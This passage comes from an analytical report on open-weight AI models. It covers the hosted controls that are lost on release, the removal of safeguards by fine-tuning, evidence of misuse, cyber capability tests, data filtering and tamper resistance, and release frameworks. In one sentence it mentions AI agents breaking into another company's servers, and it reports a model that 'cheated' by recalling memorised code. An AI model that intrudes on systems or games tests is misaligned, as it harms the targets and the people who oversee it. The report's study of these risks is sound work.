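OpenAI said its decision was about trust and accountability, but it also had a commercial interest, since Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the move turned access to models into a means of competing. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes two earlier cases involving Anthropic. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access because OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking. Providers can use their power to cut off dangerous customers against competitors too, and those competitors' customers have little say.

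### Depending on a single provider

Customers can also lose a model without any dispute, because providers regularly retire old ones. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would leave its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin warns that from that day requests for them will return an error and fine-tuned versions will stop working, so a company that paid to adapt GPT-5 will lose that work. Google instead redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' software keeps running, but its answers and costs may change.

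A company that sends GPT-5 mini a billion input tokens a month and gets back 100 million pays 450 dollars at the listed prices. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost 1,500 dollars for the same amount of text. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would cost 150 dollars, but the company would have to test whether its answers were good enough.

Shared protocols make it easier to change models, but switching still takes some work. Ana's calendar server would work unchanged with a new model, but the harness might need changes because settings differ even between models from the same company. For example, GPT-5 accepted a "minimal" reasoning level that Terra and Luna do not offer. Prompts written for one model may also work less well with another.

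A company can reduce the risk by keeping a second model tested and ready. If that model has open weights and runs on the company's own servers, no provider can retire it. The company may still face pressure to stop using it. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor told two US House committees it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

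## What control a developer loses when weights are released

OpenAI could threaten to cut off Cursor because every request to OpenAI's models passed through a service that OpenAI controlled. The same control lets a provider cut off a customer who uses a model to write malware or run a scam. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't cut off people who run downloaded copies, and it loses most of the other controls over those copies that depend on running the model itself.

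### Which controls survive a release

When a customer sends a request to a hosted chatbot, several programs handle it besides the model. The service identifies the account, and a filter, often a smaller model, can block the request before it reaches the main model. A second filter can check the answer before the customer sees it. The service may also keep a log, which staff can search for signs of abuse. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the main model and decides whether to add any of these controls.

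| Control | What a hosting developer can do | What remains after release |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | A filter published with the weights, which users can leave off |
| Identity checks | Find out who a customer is before granting access | Very little, because anyone who has the file can pass it on |
| Monitoring | Search many customers' requests for patterns of abuse | Nothing, because the requests never reach the developer |
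| Account bans | Cut off a customer | Nothing, because a downloaded model needs no account |
| Patches | Replace a faulty version for everyone at once | A corrected version that users can ignore |
| Withdrawal | Switch the model off | Removal from official download pages, while existing copies keep working |
| Content labels | Mark outputs as AI-generated | Labels only where users choose to keep them |
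| Trained-in refusals | Offer a model that declines some requests, with filters behind it | Refusals that users can remove |

Some of these controls return when another company hosts the weights. The seven providers that offered Kimi K3 on the day of its release could each filter requests and close accounts. But a customer banned by one provider can switch to another, or rent a server and run the model there. In either case, Moonshot's only control is its licence.

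Flaws are especially hard to patch in large model families. If IBM found a flaw in Granite 3.1, it could publish a corrected version, but the developers of the model's 146 descendants would each have to decide whether to rebuild theirs. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few open base models, one uncorrected flaw can make them all fail in similar ways.

The loss of content labels also affects people who never use the model. A hosted image generator can store a label in each picture's file or add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. The labelling code usually runs alongside the model, so someone running an open model can leave it out. Tse and colleagues note that people can also strip out labelling built into the weights. A fact-checker who finds a label has good evidence that a picture came from an AI system. She learns much less from finding no label,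 because the picture could be a photograph or come from an open model.

De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that it is hard for investigators to trace malicious activity to a particular open-weight model without watermarks or a provider's logs.

### Recalling a faulty model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users were using. People outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Customers did not have to do anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's service.

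That August, OpenAI released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. They contrast the two cases but don't claim that this model has a fault like GPT-4o's. If someone found one, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not find out who had the old one or make them delete it.

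If a developer takes a model off the main download sites, fewer people will find it and hosting companies may drop it, but anyone who already has a copy is unaffected. A developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, observed during the Biden administration that release can't be reversed. The same permanence protects a business from having a provider retire the model it uses, so a developer can't offer customers that protection and also keep the power to recall the model.

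### How a model loses its refusals

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the same weights that hold its other abilities, so anyone who can modify the weights can also modify the refusals. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best hope to make this laborious, a property called tamper resistance. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic tested one current model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, and could weaken its refusals while leaving most of its normal performance intact.

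One capable team can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for others to download ready to run, so few people need the skill to do this themselves. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because modifying and running these models takes a lot of computing power. Computing power is less of a barrier for smaller models, which run on an ordinary gaming computer.

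A model's safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets made models less safe. The insurance company in the earlier example could end up with a chatbot that refuses less often than the original. The company may not notice if it tests the chatbot only on insurance questions.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards on hosted models. Several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on this problem used the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. The provider of such a service can still filter and log what the altered model produces, but an open-weight developer cannot.

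### Documented misuse

The clearest harm from open models is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite sources including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes such material. The images are themselves abusive, so this harm is already documented. Casper and colleagues give no figures, so their statement does not show how much of this material would exist without open models.

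Evidence about language models is more indirect. CBS News found in October 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models that someone has modified to stop refusing requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a July count of more than 6,500 models with this or similar tags. Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain.

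These numbers show that models without refusals are easy to find, but not how many people use them or why. Some entries are probably compressed copies of the same model, since people often upload several sizes. Others may have hardly been used, and an uploader's label doesn't prove that the refusals are gone. Some users only want a model that will write violent fiction or answer a medical question without moralizing.

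The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days examining open models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet through Ollama, a popular program for running models. They found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. They could read the system prompt in about a quarter of the cases, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026).

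That is just under 2 per cent of all the models they observed, though the share could be higher or lower among models whose prompts were hidden. The study covers only people who left their computers exposed, which a careful criminal would be less likely to do. A suspicious prompt shows what a model might be used for, but not that anyone was harmed. SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade went further and called some of the activity "obviously criminal".

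Published cases of criminals using language models mostly involve closed ones, according to the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Its report *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) covers reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Criminals may well prefer closed models, which are more capable and don't require users to supply their own hardware. But many of the known cases come from companies that can search their own customers' requests, and nobody can do that for a model running on a private computer. This lack of monitoring makes open models attractive to criminals, and it would also keep their use out of the published record.

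There are signs of demand for private models. De Gregorio describes Xanthorox AI, a system built for cyberattacks that ran on private infrastructure and was offered on criminal forums in early 2025. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Both are evidence that such products exist, but not of a particular attack or its victims.

The evidence that governments use open language models in attacks is even weaker. De Gregorio expects that governments could use AI to work faster and support their human operators, but gives no example of a government doing so with an open model.

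### What open models can do in tests

Tests provide much stronger evidence of the potential for misuse than the record of actual misuse does. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated cyberattack scenarios, and the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular tested Z.AI's official release, so no one had to modify the model to stop it from refusing.

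Irregular separately tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. This suggests that a high score on familiar software may overstate how well a model would do on software it has never encountered, though it doesn't invalidate the attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports both sets of tests.

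In a more realistic test, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the code for Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Attackers can study such code to learn what was wrong, and users remain vulnerable until they receive the update. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. No attacker is known to have used these attacks, so they are evidence of capability but not of harm.

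The security company Mindgard says it got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports the claim but does not say whether anyone checked that the instructions would work. Moonshot had not answered Mindgard's warning when CBS News published its article. Closed models have similar weaknesses, but Moonshot could fix this one only in its own service and in future releases.

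### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The best closed models are still more capable than the best open ones, so for a time some dangerous abilities are available only through services that can filter and monitor their use. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight months apart.

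To calculate the lag, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it then found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that model, and averaged the time between the two dates.

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When it instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release by the stricter rule.

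Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes do not release their best models. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also suggests that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

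In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its first public estimate of the lag in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

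AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also have no defenders trying to stop the attack, so conditions are easier than a real attacker would face. GLM-5.2 cost an estimated 46 dollars per attempt, compared with 85 for either Claude model.

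A newer estimate, from October, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, did so in 56. That suggests a shorter lag, but it is a single benchmark, and Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has publicly raised concerns about GLM-5.3's release.

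A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it remained significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that its estimate cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

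### What a delay of several months is worth

Suppose a company launches a hosted model in January that is much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, and offers this ability only to customers it has vetted. If open-weight models lag hosted ones by four to seven months, one with similar skill will appear between May and August. Anyone can download it without vetting, and the company's filters and account bans have no effect on it. Those controls delay general access to the ability but do not prevent it.

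AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable tool. A browser maker can usually fix a flaw and update most users within that time. Hospitals and factories often run equipment they rarely or never update, so they may need much longer.

Some people can run open models sooner than others. Few individuals own machines that can run Kimi K3, so most would have to rent computing power from a company that might notice what they were doing. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a control that works only on closed models loses much of its effect on organised groups within months, and on anyone with a good gaming computer within about a year.

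Some kinds of misuse involve no delay because they don't need a leading model. The older version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford group linked to explicit imagery was already good enough to produce it, and many current open models can write a convincing scam email. Better filters on the newest closed models do little to prevent either, although they may stop customers who wouldn't bother to switch to an open model.

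### What hosting prevents and what it misses

A developer that keeps its weights private can control misuse, but only if it notices the misuse and acts. When Anthropic banned the users whose activity could have supported biological weapons work, it also reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about the requests, so it could not have reported the users or learned from the case.

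In July, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate law enforcement. This is evidence that hosting a model helps its developer control misuse, but the network was already using the model when OpenAI stopped it. Anthropic's analysis from June likewise describes people using models to develop malware and steal passwords and data. Monitoring can limit how long such misuse lasts even when it has not prevented it.

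These reports can't show what share of misuse the companies catch, because they include only detected cases. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic, if its account is right, show how much misuse can get through for a while. A criminal who sends a few hundred ordinary-looking requests would be much harder to notice than a company that sends millions.

Closed models can also cause harm without a malicious customer. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, and keeping the weights private did not prevent this. OpenAI could still pause or change its models afterwards, but an open-weight developer could not do the same to copies running elsewhere.

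A scammer banned from ChatGPT can open another account or switch to an open model, where no provider monitors its use and most of the evidence is on the scammer's own computer. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before their use in serious crime becomes routine.

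## Safeguards and tests that must work before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can influence how people use them only through what it does before release. It can limit what the model learns, make the safeguards harder to remove, test what an attacker could modify the model to do, and decide how quickly to release it. These measures have to work without monitoring or account bans, which only a hosted service can provide.

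### Filtering the training data

A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still contain the answers. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from learning them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

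The researchers' pipeline checks training documents in two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 91 per cent of the documents pass and go straight into the training data. Any document with two or more listed terms goes to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on 198,184 examples to distinguish text about dangerous biology from text that only uses some of the same words.

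The whole filtering process took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost around $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training a model. This share should be even smaller for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

In the main training stage, the researchers removed every document that the word list had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total. Only one version used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion tokens, so the filtering also removed many harmless documents.

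The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the researchers first removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of those tests because these subjects overlap too much with the filtered material, so the results don't show how much less useful the models would be to a vaccine researcher.

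The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. This ran for up to 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after 16 passages of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards had been added after the initial training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

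This is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about 100 dollars at the same rental price, and an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and they cover only relatively harmless material. Nobody has yet measured how much effort it would take to make a dangerous dataset.

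Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such text by itself, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same tool without the model.

### Where filtering has less effect

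OpenAI saw much less benefit from reducing the biology data used to train its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but was trained on the full biology data. After they trained o4-mini to stop refusing, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

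The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by only about half. A fact that appeared in 1,000 documents would still appear in about 500 after such a cut. OpenAI had also used filters it built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, but the comparison with o4-mini does not show what those filters achieved.

An experiment at Anthropic had a result between these two. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to chance and left its useful abilities intact.

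Filtering training data is less effective against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this is because a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing specific facts, whereas details of virology come from a small set of documents that a developer can find and remove.

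The hardest knowledge to filter is both useful and dangerous. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of cybersecurity, which helps people fix and exploit software flaws, and virology, which is needed both to develop vaccines and to design a deadly pathogen. If a developer filters out reports of software flaws, its model gets worse at both fixing and exploiting them.

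Removing hacking material from the training data might not be enough, since a model that has learned to follow a program's logic closely may also be able to find its flaws. Z.AI titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model's hacking skill came partly from general training in programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

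### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model harder to modify. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, changes the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces for the next layer to work from. It trains small LoRA corrections that push the activations for dangerous text in an unrelated direction, so that later layers can't use them, while leaving the activations for harmless text alone.

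In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this kind of training worked about as well as filtering until someone modified the model. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, probably because the training hides knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training can recover it. A model that never learned the material has to be taught it from the beginning.

Developers often report that such defences withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues' review, published in March 2026. At the speed of the attack on the filtered models, 300 steps take about half an hour. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making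 a model "unlearn" dangerous material.

Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering because it can stop a model from answering dangerous questions even when the answer is in the prompt. Combining the two gave the best protection in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the relevant text.

The researchers also tried to teach models false biology with rewritten versions of the sensitive documents. Fine-tuning on these often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect the models became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

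### Removable modules

Filtering forces a developer to choose one version of the model for everybody. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method for training a single model whose dangerous knowledge can be removed. The work is a collaboration between the AI companies AE Studio and Anthropic.

In ordinary training, every document can affect any of the model's weights. GRAM adds separate modules to the model and directs what it learns from a given subject, such as virology, into one of them. The developer can then delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it in a hosted version for vetted laboratories. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. GRAM is an attempt to solve the bundling problem that Moonshot faced with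 Kimi K3.

In the team's experiments, deleting a module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the data would have, without making the rest of the model worse. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, says it stayed out "even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in". In the experiments, the model resisted this retraining at least as well as models treated with conventional unlearning methods, but those methods are weak, so this alone doesn't show that a determined attacker would fail.

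The largest model the team tested had 5 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. Anthropic does not use the method in its products. Dario Amodei called it promising in Anthropic's July statement on open weights, but nobody has shown that it works at the size of the models that worry him. The method would probably also share filtering's weakness, since a model without the virology module could still read a virology paper.

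### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

None of these safeguards is permanent, so a developer also needs to know what its model could do without them. Most tests before an open-weight release measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, which is a poor guide to how it would behave after someone retrains it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as possible.

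Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities hardly changed.

They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and public and internal datasets, including laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

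They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
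| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

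The biology training helped considerably, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking training made little difference. The model usually failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them.

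OpenAI concluded that the release would add little risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already posed. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The tests support OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk for gpt-oss in August 2025, with some reservations. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become. Fine-tuning them would probably have reduced gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion more cautious. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI had judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but it was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as if it could.

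A different attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI's training data was fairly small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The company did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out, and it used simple agent harnesses. Its biology tests mostly covered individual laboratory steps and could not show whether someone would complete a whole project.

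A more basic weakness of marginal risk as a standard is that many small increases can add up to a severe total risk. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release changes little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk too.

OpenAI at least said what kind of attacker it had in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that many evaluations leave this vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. He proposes describing each attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is no help to a lone novice with a month might still help a funded team with two years. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger,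 who told Canada's parliament that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### What a staged release can reveal

Developers can only test for misuse they have thought of. In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first, then a larger one, and publishes the weights last, if at all. At each stage, the developer can look for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2.

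Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the model's potential for harm as well as good. Selected security companies first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened wider access through its API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave defenders some time to prepare, but Irregular's tests showed that the officially released model did not refuse to help with hacking.

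A hosted trial shows how people use a model as it is, but not what they will do once they can change the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could learn more about this by also offering fine-tuning through its API during the trial. The developer would place few limits on the training data, so that malicious users had little reason to disguise what they were doing. Attackers could still wait for the weights, so a trial that reveals little misuse doesn't prove that the release will be safe.

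Researchers are also looking for options between a hosted model and a full release. In a split deployment, customers run most of the layers on their own machines while the developer keeps a few on its server. The developer can still cut off access, but the two sides must exchange data for every token, which slows the model. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody knows how hard that would be with a large model. Another option is to publish encrypted weights that work only with inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than GPT-2.

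### Setting lower risk thresholds for open weights

Many developers of closed models set thresholds in advance for abilities in areas such as biology, and must add particular safeguards if a model reaches one. Many of these safeguards work only if the developer hosts the model. Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore argue, in a framework published in November 2026, that the thresholds should be lower for open-weight models.

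| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what oversight people use the model | It can run anywhere, with no central monitoring |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Anyone can obtain and modify it |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do that makes harm possible | The developer must judge what others could train it to do |
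| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can adapt the model too, but may be slower than attackers |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. The same model could therefore be unacceptable to release before hospitals have updated their software and DNA suppliers screen their orders, but acceptable afterwards.

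Developers consider four kinds of actor who might misuse a system: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the original developer's. They have to consider all four together, because ordinary users can download a system that a professional team has modified.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation if the risk would be acceptable even from versions without safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If the developer learns after release that a model belongs in the red zone, hosting platforms and others have to limit the damage.

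Under the framework, developers should also repeat tests after any material change to the model's training, tools or release method, and periodically review whether many small increases in risk have added up. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without grows with the model's size, so developers should estimate this difference before deciding how large a model to train.

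Tse and colleagues give sound reasons why the thresholds should differ, but they do not say by how much. They ask for an overall judgement instead of a score on each dimension, which leaves a lot to the discretion of the company that wants to release the model. Societal resilience is especially hard to judge, because weights published in a country with good defences can also be used against countries without them. The framework does not cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk.

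### Which developers publish these tests

Very few open-weight developers report testing what happens when someone tampers with their models. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular language-model families released between January and October 2025, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. Only OpenAI reported such tests, for gpt-oss. Six of the ten developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in three sentences or fewer. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release.

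The image and video generators in the same survey had even less documentation. Their developers reported no tampering tests, although Casper and colleagues chose these models because people commonly use them to make deepfakes. Only the developers of FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned selecting data for safety.

Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the survey does not cover releases since October 2025. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5, one of the ten language models, mentioned none of these measures. Z.AI has since helped write a framework that calls testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any open-weight release.

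## Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

Worst-case tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, but security teams, hospitals and safety researchers download weights too. If a model helps these users more than it helps attackers, releasing it could make people safer even though it is dangerous.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

During the debate over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe developed a way to compare how much openness helps defenders and attackers. They noticed that both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security, where people often say that attackers will find a flaw anyway and that secrecy protects nobody. The developers of Grover, for example, used these arguments to justify publishing a fake-news generator. Shevlane and Dafoe asked what has to be true for such arguments to work.

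Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on counterfactual possession, meaning whether each side would have obtained the knowledge even if nobody had published it. It also depends on each side's absorption and application capacity, the ability to understand a publication and put it to use. A finished tool requires much less of this ability than a theoretical paper does.

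The other three factors concern only the defence. Disclosing a danger helps more if many extra people then start looking for a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if the solution is easy to distribute. For example, a company can fix its own website in minutes, but replacing a faulty type of lock requires a visit to every door that has one.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. They are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have discovered it. A simple multiplication with invented numbers illustrates the idea:

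effect of publication = chance of being able to use it × chance of not getting it otherwise

| Attacker | Able to use it | Would not get it otherwise | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Organised criminal group | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| State agency | 100% | 10% | 10% |

Who gains from publication depends on the kind of information a developer publishes. A scientific insight that only a few people could have had is new even to a state agency. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who could not have paid for the training. If someone uploads a ready-to-run version of the model that never refuses, the novice's 5 per cent might become 40.

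Defenders, like attackers, gain most from openness when they can use what is released but couldn't have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the defender is sometimes a large technology company such as Facebook, which could have made the discovery itself and so gains little from reading about it. A small hospital, by contrast, gains nothing from weights it can't run.

### A software flaw, a hacking model and a pathogen

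The table applies these factors to three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the first and last, but they wrote in 2020, when no model could carry out much of a cyberattack.

| Question | A flaw in one program | A model that can hack | A method for making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, by searching for it | Some states could build one; others must evade a hosted model's filters | Few could discover it themselves |
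| Could they use it? | Yes, sometimes with little skill | Yes, if they have the hardware | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
| Who would work on a defence? | The program's maker | Anyone who maintains software | A limited number of laboratories |
| Does a solution exist? | Almost always | For most software flaws, but not for tricks played on people | Sometimes |
| How fast does it spread? | Days or weeks, through automatic updates | Quickly to browsers, slowly to hospital equipment | Months or years |

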